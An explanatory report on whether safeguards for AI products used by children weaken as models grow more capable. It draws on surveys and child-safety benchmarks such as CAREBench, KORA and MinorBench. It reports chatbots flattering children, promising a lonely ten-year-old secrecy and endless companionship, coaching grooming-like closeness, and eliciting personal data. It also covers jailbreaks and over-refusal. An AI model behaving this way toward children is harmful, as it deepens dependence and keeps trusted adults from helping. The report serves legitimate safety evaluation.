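# Whether safeguards for child-facing AI become harder to maintain as models become more capable

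## The claim and the protections it concerns

Child-facing AI is any AI product that children use, even if its maker intended it for everyone. It includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps that simulate a friend or partner, school tools and talking toys. Most of these products run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write replies. Companies replace the models every few months, usually with more capable ones, meaning ones that do better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harmful interaction, such as model training, instructions, filters, age checks, parental controls or limits on features. There are reasons to expect that rising capability could either weaken safeguards or strengthen them.

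Many children already use AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,211 Americans surveyed, aged 9 to 17, had used AI in their free time. The popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet the same survey found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds use AI. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds in the UK use AI. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries and found that about two-thirds regularly use AI tools. Many children never decided to start using AI, because it often arrives inside search engines and messaging apps they already have, as LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) describes.

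It is harder to tell what young people use chatbots for. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed American teenagers in autumn 2025: 57% had used chatbots to find information, 54% for schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12%, or about one in eight, for emotional support or advice. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found a much higher figure when it surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of them use chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Growth in use may explain some of the difference, but JED's category is also far wider. It would probably include a boy who asks ChatGPT whether a chemistry test will ruin his grades.

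### The two arguments

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. More capable models can do more. They hold longer conversations, play roles more convincingly, handle images and voice, and act inside other software.
2. The more a model can do, the harder it is to list in advance the ways a conversation with a child could go wrong.
3. Safeguards block only what their designers foresaw, or what a model learned to recognise from examples.
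4. Therefore the protection of children falls behind as models improve.

Product history gives the first premise some support. OpenAI's announcement of its principles for users under 18 reports that the company has had to extend teen protections to new products such as group chats and its web browser. On the second premise, Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that someone can classify a pornographic website's library before a child arrives, whereas a chatbot writes each reply on the spot and leaves nothing to screen beforehand. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) adds that many failures begin before any prohibited content appears, for instance when a reply deepens a child's reliance on the chatbot. Both points apply equally to weak and strong chatbots, so they show that the list of dangers is incomplete, but not whether capability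 makes it longer. On the third premise, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) concedes that the company's software for detecting harmful content depends on clear definitions of that content, which even experienced teams struggle to write.

The opposing argument starts from the same progress.

1. A more capable model infers more from the same words, including that the writer is probably a child and what the child is after.
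2. It follows instructions more closely, so a company's rules for young users take effect in more conversations.
3. It is harder to trick, because it more often recognises a harmful request in disguise.
4. Filters and age checks are often models too, and improve along with the rest.
5. Therefore protection keeps pace with capability, or gains on it.

Stéphie Herlin of KORA, a project that tests child safety in AI models, takes a version of this view. Herlin argues in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models can already behave differently with children, but companies have not made this the default. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that screens text against a written policy, is an example of the fourth premise. A developer who learns of a new danger can describe it in a paragraph instead of training a new detector on thousands of examples.

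The two arguments differ on whether safeguards cover only the situations their designers foresaw. Safeguards extend further if a model can apply a principle, such as "do not encourage a child to keep secrets from every adult", to situations nobody wrote down, but not if the principle carries over only to cases that resemble the training examples. The optimistic argument also has a weakness, because a model may not use an ability it has. A model that could work out that the user is eleven may still answer as it would an adult, unless training or instructions make it act on the inference.

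Some measures avoid this dispute because they do not depend on predicting what a conversation will contain. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers building safety into the design process for this reason. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, she says that this approach better "future proofs" products against risks nobody has yet conceived.

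### One message through a typical product

Suppose a fourteen-year-old footballer opens a chatbot late one evening and asks how little she could eat and still get through the season.

A company may sort a child's account by age before she types anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age of the account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, the company applies the safer settings, and an adult placed there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie. The age check determines which rules the later layers of protection apply, for example by moving a user into ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for under-18s, but it doesn't block anything itself. Because it classifies accounts rather than the people using them, a borrowed login or a shared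 family tablet can defeat it unintentionally.

The product then sends her question to the model along with instructions she never sees, often called a system prompt. These can state her age group, rule out topics or ask for simpler language. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested how much the answers change when a single sentence in the instructions says that the user is a child aged 7 to 11. A company can rewrite such instructions in an afternoon, but they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

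The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline or redirect certain requests. The model can draw on the whole conversation, so if the girl mentioned three messages ago that she has stopped eating lunch, it can take that into account. It also has the widest choice of responses. It can explain what a growing athlete needs, decline to name a number, ask how she is feeling, or suggest that she talk to a parent or coach. OpenAI's under-18 principles call for safer alternatives and encouragement to seek trusted offline support, but OpenAI describes them as intended behaviour, so they don't guarantee how the model will respond. Changing what a model has learned usually takes further training.

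A filter is a separate model or rule that screens what the user writes or what the main model answers. It compares the text with a definition of what to catch, and the product can then stop the message, replace the reply or mark the exchange for review. The policies that OpenAI released for such filters cover six areas, including harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, and romantic or violent roleplay. Much depends on how the definition is worded. A narrow one lets the footballer's question through because the question contains nothing explicit, while a broad one may also stop her teammate from asking what to eat before a match. Refusing harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones is called overblocking.

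The parent is the last layer of protection. If the family has linked its accounts, a sign of serious danger can trigger a notification to the parent. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI limits these notifications to certain high-risk situations, to which it is adding eating disorders, and restricts what the parent learns. An alert depends on an earlier layer detecting the problem, and it may come after the reply. But it can bring in an adult who knows the girl, which no earlier layer does directly. Parents can also set quiet hours, which would have prevented the late-evening exchange without any judgement about its content.

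Many products lack some of these layers. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model inherits the refusal training but has to supply the other layers itself. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, so a user can remove even the refusal training.

### Three meanings of "harder to maintain"

A safeguard can become harder to maintain in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

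A more capable model may produce more failures for the same effort spent on safeguards. For example, a company might switch to such a model, leave its instructions and filters unchanged, and find that eight in a hundred risky conversations go wrong, up from five.

Keeping failures constant may take more effort. The company gets back to five in a hundred, but only by doubling the number of testers, running a larger filter or refusing more harmless questions. Anyone who looked only at the failure rate would conclude that nothing had changed. This change is the hardest of the three to check because outsiders seldom know what a company spends on this work.

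Or the protection may not last as long. A fix that once held for a year might now hold for three months before a new model or a new attack undoes it. Children would then be exposed between fixes, even if the average failure rate stayed low and upkeep took few resources. A test run only once cannot detect that fixes are lasting less time.

### Children and attackers

The footballer wants an answer and doesn't know that a safeguard is in her way. Other users try to defeat the safeguard with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give answers its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most general safety tests were developed with this second kind of user in mind, which is why *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) selects questions that children might realistically ask, not only extreme scenarios. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues distinguish similarly between a "vulnerable minor", who may come to harm through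 their own use of AI, and a "bad actor", who wants the model's help in harming a child. The bad actor may be another child, and a fifteen-year-old determined to get around the age settings is both an attacker and a minor.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of user test a safeguard differently. For children who ask ordinary questions, the relevant measure is the share of questions that get a bad answer. An attacker can keep trying until something works. If a safeguard fails on a fraction p of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts can still make a product easy to break even if it is fairly safe for a curious child. Greater capability may also improve one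 kind of protection more than the other, since a model that is better at guessing a user's age is not necessarily better at resisting a skilled deceiver.

Accidental and deliberate attempts to get around safeguards are harder to distinguish in long conversations. A child who keeps asking "but why?" can push a model towards an unsuitable explanation as effectively as someone who planned to get one.

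### How a child-safety benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules. Researchers can't reasonably put real children through thousands of conversations about self-harm, so in many child-safety benchmarks a second language model plays the child. It is given a character and a situation, and it writes the child's messages, reading the tested model's reply to each message before writing the next.

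KIDBench, the benchmark that Arif and colleagues built for ages 7 to 11, has 500 single questions and 100 scenarios for longer conversations. The researchers wrote the single questions after studying public posts about what children ask. In one of the scenarios, the simulated child has overheard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and asks innocent follow-up questions about it. The single questions come in three conditions: nothing indicates a child, the wording implies one, or the hidden instructions state the age. Comparing the conditions shows how much a model picks up without being told the user's age, which is the subject of the optimistic argument's first premise.

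How realistic a simulated child is depends on its script. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) builds simulated children from lists of personality traits and interests, and has a model with weaker safeguards play them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) does not claim that such characters replicate real children, because checking this would take large collections of real conversations between children and AI, which do not yet exist. The method is therefore better for comparing models under equal conditions than for estimating how often real children come to harm. KORA uses the same simulated child and judge for every model it tests to allow such comparisons.

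An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers against a written scoring guide. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), judges replaced people largely because human grading is slow and expensive. In KIDBench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support and clear boundaries, so a bare refusal does not earn full marks. Arif and colleagues chose their judge from seven candidates for its consistency, valid outputs and low cost. It also graded more harshly than the other six, so another judge would probably have given every model higher scores. CAREBench uses a panel of three judges and reports a failure rate, the share of answers that the panel finds unacceptable. This rate does not reflect how serious the failures are, and it does not penalize overblocking, the refusal of harmless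 questions.

How far to trust the judges depends on what one compares them with. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues calibrated theirs against the ratings of 30 parents and a clinical psychologist, but parents do not always agree. When a second parent rated a sample of the same answers, the two verdicts matched 78% of the time. The usual correction for luck is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

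which is 0 for pure chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The parents reached 0.525, which implies that about 54% agreement would have come from chance alone. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), a test of answers to teenagers, three AI judges from different model families agreed 85.3% of the time, with a κ of 0.694. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Judges that agree with one another may also share a mistake, and AISI notes that some studies have found systematic biases in them.

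Most of these tests send questions straight to the model, bypassing the age check, the company's filters and the parental alert. KORA has a separate test for consumer apps that uses the real interface with the default safeguards on. A model may do poorly on its own while the product built on it does well, or the reverse.

Testing either argument also requires a measure of capability, but published comparisons often give only a model's release date or its size, meaning the number of adjustable values it contains. KIDBench includes one model with 70 billion of these values and another with 27 billion, but size alone doesn't show which is more capable. Release dates are also misleading, because companies often release a small, cheap model months after a large one. Herlin warns against assuming that newer models are safer. A company may also change its safety training between releases, so scores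 can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to capability. Comparing models of different sizes from one generation of the same family partly avoids this problem, because the company usually trains them in similar ways.

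## Harmful conversations that contain nothing forbidden

The pessimistic argument's second premise, that harm becomes harder to anticipate as models can do more, is most plausible for conversations in which no single message breaks a rule. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* (2026), a simulated ten-year-old told an AI app that no one really understood her, and the app answered that it would choose her every day, never leave and keep her secret. Friends tell each other such things, and a filter for banned subjects would find none here. The reply is harmful because a product is making these promises to a lonely child and the reply mentions no adult who could help her.

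### Why filters miss them

Filters work best on subjects that have few innocent uses, because a company can block them without losing much that is useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes this point about deliberate misuse. Comfort and praise are different because they usually do a child good.

In a hypothetical example, an app sends children 10,000 comforting replies, 100 of which feed an unhealthy attachment. A filter that catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 would flag 585 replies, 495 of them wrongly. The company can either block hundreds of kind replies or relax the filter and let more harmful ones through. Explicit material has more distinctive wording, so a filter for it might wrongly flag only 0.1% of the harmless replies, or about 10, while correctly flagging 90.

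Dependence also takes time to develop. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, describes a participant who kept returning to a character called Psychologist with stress and negative thoughts. Any one of those exchanges might have helped. The study counts 25 instances of emotional dependence occurring together with a relational harm, most often growing dependency (11) or negative emotions (10).

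Harmful coaching can build up in the same way. apgard, an organisation that tests AI for youth safety, ran 1,380 mental health scenarios on 18 models. Most failures came after the first reply, as the model accepted the child's view of the situation and moved on to advice, explanations or help with keeping a secret. The footballer might likewise ask for a match-day meal plan, then a lighter version, then what to tell her mother when she skips dinner. A filter that checks each message separately would probably pass the first two requests. One that checks the whole conversation can do better, but someone still has to define where support turns into harm.

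### Eleven apps from a child's side

KORA Apps, published in July 2026, tested 11 of the AI products children use most, including Character.AI, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI. It used simulated children aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, and a judge scored each conversation 0, 1 or 2. According to KORA's methodology, each app went through four conversations for each of 26 risks, for a total of 1,144 conversations across the 11 apps. The judge failed 47% of them.

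Most apps responded safely when a child raised sexual abuse, hate speech or bias. They did worse on grooming, manipulation, attachment, emotional reliance and personal data. Seven of the 11 gave a child advice on growing closer to a man in his twenties. Ten let a child share a name, an address and a daily school routine without warning them. One went along with a teenager missing sports training to keep chatting.

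KORA also made 22 checks of each product's visible design, such as its sign-up process, settings and privacy policy, and combined them with the conversation results into a grade from A to E. No app earned an A, and only one earned a B. The settings generally looked safer than the conversations were, so a list of parental controls can make a product seem safer than it is. The design checks still found a serious gap in eight apps, which gave a child who wanted to report abuse no real way to reach an authority that could act. School apps handled conversations more safely than companions and general assistants.

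Flattery predicted failure better than any other behaviour. The safest apps acknowledged a child's feelings without amplifying them. Resisting roleplay tricks and pointing the child to a trusted adult were also associated with better results, but less strongly. The link between flattery and failure is a correlation across 11 products, and both measures probably came from the same conversations, so it does not show that removing flattery would prevent the other failures.

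KORA acknowledges several limits. Experts validated the scenarios, but the simulated child may not talk like a real one. The tests were in English and in the United States, and each score describes an app on the day of the test. A low score indicates a risk but doesn't prove harm to any particular child. The conversations were too short to capture a bond that grows over weeks, so the results may understate the problem of attachment. KORA Apps shows that quiet failures are common in current products, but it can't show whether capability makes them more common, because the apps differ in their instructions and filters as well as their models.

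### How new features add cases

Fluent conversation lets children treat a model as a confidant when they might otherwise use it like a search box. Other abilities create more situations in which a conversation can be harmful without containing anything forbidden.

- **Memory** lets something a child mentioned in March shape an answer in June. It also gives the child a shared history to lose.
- **Voice** may strengthen attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged this possibility for some users of its human-like voice. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the choice between text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice influenced emotional dependence.
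- **Image input** can reveal things a child did not mean to share, such as a school badge in the background. Models have become good at using such details. By mid-2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute, they outperformed experts at solving laboratory problems from pictures and text.
- **The power to act on accounts** can turn a bad answer into a sent message or a purchase. The institute examined more than 1,000 public finance tools for AI systems and found that new ones increasingly let the AI carry out transactions as well as read data. These tools aren't made for children, but they show where general assistants are heading.

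Each capability that can be on or off doubles the number of cases. KORA's 26 risks and two age groups make 52 cases. If memory, voice and image input can each be on or off, there are 2³ = 8 combinations, which raises the total to 52 × 8 = 416. Adding the power to act on accounts would double that to 832.

Testing would have to grow at the same rate. KORA uses 104 conversations per app, an average of two for each of the 52 cases. Covering 416 cases equally well would take 832 conversations per app, or 9,152 for all 11. Even two conversations per case are too few to detect failures reliably. If an app fails a certain case one time in five, the probability that neither conversation shows the problem is 0.8² = 0.64.

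However, many of the combinations in this count are not new problems. A child who gives away her address runs much the same risk whether she types it or says it aloud. If features never interacted, testers could check the 52 cases once without any features and once with each feature alone. Three features would then require 52 × 4 = 208 cases, and each further feature would add 52 instead of doubling the total. The total would double with each feature only if features interacted, for example if memory and voice together created an attachment that neither creates alone.

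Features such as memory and a voice are also separate from a model's capability. A company can add them to a weak model, as some makers of AI toys may do, or leave them out of a strong one. Better models make these features more attractive to sell, but the company still decides whether to add them for children.

### Persuasion, flattery and attachment

Greater capability could also make familiar situations more dangerous. For example, a more persuasive model could do more damage with the same bad advice. To test this, researchers need to separate the effects of a model's size from those of the later training that companies use to shape its manner and behaviour.

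The best evidence comes from research on persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested single messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and their advantage seemed to come only from staying coherent and on topic. Conversation gives a model more room to influence someone, so the team studied it next. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale.

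Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points of persuasion, or 1.8 points among models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. On the fitted line, gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take roughly 160 times the computing power (10^(3.5/1.59)). A method that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies also raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

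It is less clear whether persuasiveness rises with scale among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, says it does. The paper's estimate is a rise of 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in scale, but the interval runs from −1.2 to +1.9, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, draw the stronger conclusion that gains in general capability have made models more persuasive. In their two experiments with 19,145 participants, recent models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did, which earlier models had not. But their ranking of the models fits this explanation poorly. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on Humanity's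 Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Differences in how companies train their models could explain this ranking better than capability does.

How much a model writes also seems to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. A company could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, without predicting what a child will ask. Most of the persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But a child who talks to the same app every evening may be persuaded again before the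 effect fades.

The evidence on flattery has changed since early tests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in flattery over time. In their experiment with 1,500 participants, people found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so competition may not push companies towards ever more flattery. However, the participants were deciding on matters such as investments and public policy, and a lonely ten-year-old may want something quite different from a chatbot.

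Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied attachment in a trial that kept model size constant. They altered the internal calculations of one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions made participants about 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended than the relationship-avoiding ones did. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off. Access to earlier chats had little effect on attachment, although it made the model seem slightly more like a friend. This is evidence against memory being a large danger by itself, at least for adults over one month.

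Newer models show more relationship-seeking behavior. When Kirk and colleagues scored this behavior from 1 to 10 in 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the average rose by 0.95 points a year. They suggest that companies may cause this by training models on people's reactions to short exchanges, in which warmth is most appealing. In their month-long trial, that appeal faded while attachment grew, and participants' emotional and social health did not improve.

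Direct evidence on whether model size affects attachment is much weaker. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), 19 adults chatted for two minutes each with robot faces running models of three sizes, and showed no significant preference for the largest. Such a small, brief test could easily miss a real difference. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) analyses users' reactions when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Those reactions at least show that people can remain attached to an older model when a newer one arrives.

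A model's size has a modest effect on how well it persuades adults, and later training can have a larger one. Training can also make users more attached to a model of the same size. Children may react more strongly than adults. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues cite research indicating that children are worse at detecting manipulation and more willing to trust a machine that responds socially.

### Whether more capable models fail less

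CAREBench, which Krishna-Kumar and colleagues published in June 2026, compares seven leading models on 500 prompts in 12 risk categories. Four categories cover risks to vulnerable minors, such as emotional dependency or using the model as a therapist, and the other eight cover bad actors. Judges score each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and an answer fails at 1.7 or above.

| Model | Failure rate | Average score of failed answers |
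|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% | 2.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 2.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% | 2.76 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% | 3.96 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% | 3.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% | 2.79 |

In both cases where the benchmark includes two models from the same company, the newer one did better. Capability explains much less of the difference between companies. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were both leading models in early 2026, yet GPT-5.4 failed about eight times as often. The failure rate then fell from 58.0% for GPT-5.4 to 21.7% for GPT-5.5. That drop looks too large to come from a gain in general ability alone, and a change in safety training is a likelier explanation.

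GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges, with a quarter of the weight in the final score. The researchers chose the weights to match human ratings, so its ratings evidently helped identify bad answers, at least when it had examples to compare them with. Yet it gave bad answers itself more than half the time. This fits the weakness in the optimistic argument, which is that a model may have an ability and not use it.

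The ranking may be biased toward Claude models, since Claude Opus 4.6 carried 70% of the judging weight and the two Claude models came first. The judging panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule one out. A model that refused every prompt would have passed 99.9% of the time, so some models may have failed less often because they refused more often.

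The best model's remaining failures give the pessimistic argument some support. Claude Fable 5 almost never failed in several categories of deliberate misuse, but it failed 26% of the prompts about replacing a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependency. All seven models failed a prompt from a user grieving because an update had changed the chatbot's personality. Models seem to have improved more slowly where the right answer requires both warmth and distance. CAREBench probably understates this difficulty, because it tests one message at a time and cannot detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

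### One disposition for many cases

An experienced teacher can handle most of what a pupil might say with a few habits, such as never agreeing to keep a worrying secret, and doesn't need a list of 416 situations. If a model can acquire similar habits, designers don't have to foresee every case, and the number of combinations matters much less.

Some evidence suggests that a general instruction can change a model's behaviour in situations the instruction does not describe. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invite flattery and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. A general instruction to put accuracy first reduced flattery in every model, without describing the individual scenarios. It also made the models colder where comfort was appropriate, which would also be bad for a child in distress. About half of these new failures were severe.

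apgard's results also point to partial success. Telling the models that they were speaking to a child improved every model in all four of its mental health categories. But scores stayed low for some specific problems, including the concealment of self-harm and curiosity about it. Knowing that the user was a child did not reliably tell the models what a child in that situation needed.

Neither result shows that a disposition covers situations nobody listed, because outsiders do not know which situations the companies used in training. A company could test this by training a model on some risks and withholding others. One possible measure is

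T = (fall in failure rate on withheld risks) / (fall in failure rate on trained risks).

Suppose a company trains a model on 18 of KORA's 26 risks, and failures on those fall from 40% to 10%. If failures on the other eight fall only from 40% to 34%, T is 6/30 = 0.2, and the model has mostly learned particular cases. If they fall to 13%, T is 0.9, and the model has learned something general. Repeating the experiment on several sizes of one model family would show whether T rises with capability, which must be true for the optimistic argument to hold. The withheld risks would have to differ in kind from the trained ones. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues plan to use unpublished prompts in future tests, which can reveal whether companies have tuned their models to the public ones. But new prompts from the same pool would not test an unfamiliar kind of harm.

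Tests with simulated children cannot settle the question alone, because researchers can only script dangers they have already thought of. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data because only they can see how children's reliance develops over time. Researchers could then measure what share of the harmful conversations after each new model's release fitted no existing risk category. If that share kept rising as models became more capable, it would be the most direct evidence that harm is getting harder to anticipate.

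## Child-safety scores across successive model releases

Until AI companies share data on how children use their products, outsiders can best judge the effect of updates by giving successive models the same test. KORA tested 32 models from nine companies this way. Newer models scored better at Anthropic and worse at Google and xAI, while OpenAI's scores rose substantially and then fell.

### Two tests from 2025

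Two earlier tests show how much a child-safety score depends on the questions and instructions that testers choose. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) wrote 299 questions that a child might innocently ask, adapting some from the logs of a chatbot used in schools. They sent these to six models under four versions of the hidden instructions.

GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of MinorBench's questions when it was told only that it was a teaching assistant for children. It refused 97.0% when it was told that it was a maths tutor for 12-year-olds and should not answer anything irrelevant. A tutor with those instructions would probably also refuse a harmless question about dinosaurs, so the rise doesn't show that the model got better at judging what suits a child. Adding a line that asked for safe and age-appropriate answers lowered refusals to 89.3%, perhaps because the model began to answer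 some questions carefully, which MinorBench counts as a failure.

In *Safe-Child-LLM*, people graded models' answers to 200 prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for teenagers. The share of safe answers ranged from about 71.5% for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to 95% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 94.5%. On KORA, however, GPT-4o scored nearly 40 points below GPT-5.2, so its score there was at most slightly above 60 out of 100. Many of the *Safe-Child-LLM* prompts come from collections written to test misuse by adults, and their dangers may be easier to recognise than those in KORA's conversations.

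### How KORA tests a model

KORA lists 25 risks in eight categories, which range from sexual exploitation to "developmental risk", meaning harm to a child's thinking and independence. It combines each risk with three age groups (7–9, 10–12 and 13–17) and ten motives a child might have for starting the conversation, which makes 750 combinations. A language model drafts eight outlines for each combination, 6,000 in all, and a further step turns each outline into a detailed scenario.

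DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, plays the child. It and the tested model write three messages each, and an AI judge (GPT-5.2 by default) then grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary.

With so many conversations, chance has little effect on the overall result. For a pass rate p measured over n conversations, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's score is near 50%, the margin of error for a run of all 6,000 scenarios is 1.3 points, so an 11-point fall would be far too large to be due to chance. But each risk is tested with only 80 conversations per age group, which raises the margin to 11 points. A model could therefore appear to have become worse at handling grooming with 7- to 9-year-olds when it had not changed.

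### Scores by company and release

Models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average, according to Herlin. Anthropic's six models scored similarly, with a median of 75%, and even the weakest scored above OpenAI's median of 55%. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart, and Mistral's median was 13%.

| Company | Models compared | Change in KORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Successive Claude models | Steady rise |
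| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | Up nearly 40 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant and to GPT-5.4 | Down in both cases |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash to the Gemini 3 models | Down |
| xAI | Three consecutive Grok releases | Down about 11 points |

All four companies made their models more capable over this period, but their child-safety scores did not all move in the same direction. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain how a model treats children, and each company's training choices probably matter more. Capability may still have some effect, but the differences between companies are large enough to hide it.

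### Homework and companionship

The models scored highest on bias, hate and societal harm, which companies have worked on for years. They scored lowest on problems that arise in ordinary use, averaging 14% for cognitive atrophy (doing a child's thinking for them), 16% for academic dishonesty, 27% for parasocial attachment (a one-sided bond with the chatbot) and 28% for handling mental health.

The homework scores suggest that serving adults can conflict with serving children. An adult who asks for an essay usually wants a finished essay. A company that trains its model to satisfy such requests also trains it to do a twelve-year-old's homework, and a more capable model does that homework better. But a small model can behave differently. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 73% on academic dishonesty.

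Because the overall score averages these categories, two models with the same total may have quite different weaknesses. A parent who worries mostly about self-harm could be misled by an average that gives weight to essay writing.

### When the model knows the child's age

KORA ran the test a second time with the child's age in the model's instructions. Without any new training, every model improved, by 26 points on average. That is more than twice the fall over the three Grok releases and about two-thirds of OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2.

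Scores rose by 27 points for both physical and legal safety and online safety, and by 21 for educational integrity, but by only 14 for psychological and emotional safety and 8 for bias and societal harm. If the score for handling mental health rose by the same 14 points as its category, it would reach only 42%. Herlin lists 27 as the biggest gain, so an equally weighted average of the eight categories could not exceed about 22. KORA must therefore weight them differently or calculate the average in another way.

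This result is the basis for Herlin's view that the model has the ability but doesn't use it by default. A line of instructions can't teach a model much about children, so most of the knowledge it used must have come from training. Part of the problem can therefore be fixed without waiting for a better model.

The KORA test has two limitations. It gave the models the child's age, so it doesn't show that they could have worked it out. Each scenario also contains a risk, so a model that became more guarded about everything would score higher too. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask harmless questions under the same instructions and count how many the model refused.

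Models that more often suggested turning to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult tended to score higher, and this habit accounted for 77% of the variation in scores between models (R² = 0.77). Admitting uncertainty accounted for 31%, and avoiding humanlike behaviour for about 1%. The 77% figure may be inflated, because a judge looking for a safe answer is likely to give credit for mentioning an adult. In KORA's later test of apps, pointing to an adult was a weaker sign of safety than resisting flattery, so adding "talk to someone you trust" to every reply wouldn't necessarily make a product safe.

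### How an update can lower child safety

An update can make a model more capable but less safe for children. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google and xAI knows exactly why their scores fell, but there are several plausible explanations.

Training for a new ability may weaken what a model learned earlier. MinorBench tested both Llama 3.3 70B and a version that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Under the strictest tutoring instructions, the original refused 92.6% of the unsuitable questions and the reasoning version refused 22.4%. The two are the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Khoo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may need different instructions or may overthink. Or the extra training may have contained few examples of refusing, and so weakened the earlier refusal training. A developer who replaced the original with the reasoning version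 and kept the same instructions would have lost most of the protection.

A change in a model's default manner can have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 Chat, the conversational version of GPT-5.2, scored 12 points below GPT-5.2 on KORA. For example, a company might make its chatbot more curious about users because adults enjoy being asked about their day. When an eight-year-old mentions her football club, the friendlier chatbot would ask where it is and when she trains, drawing out personal information that the old version would not have asked for.

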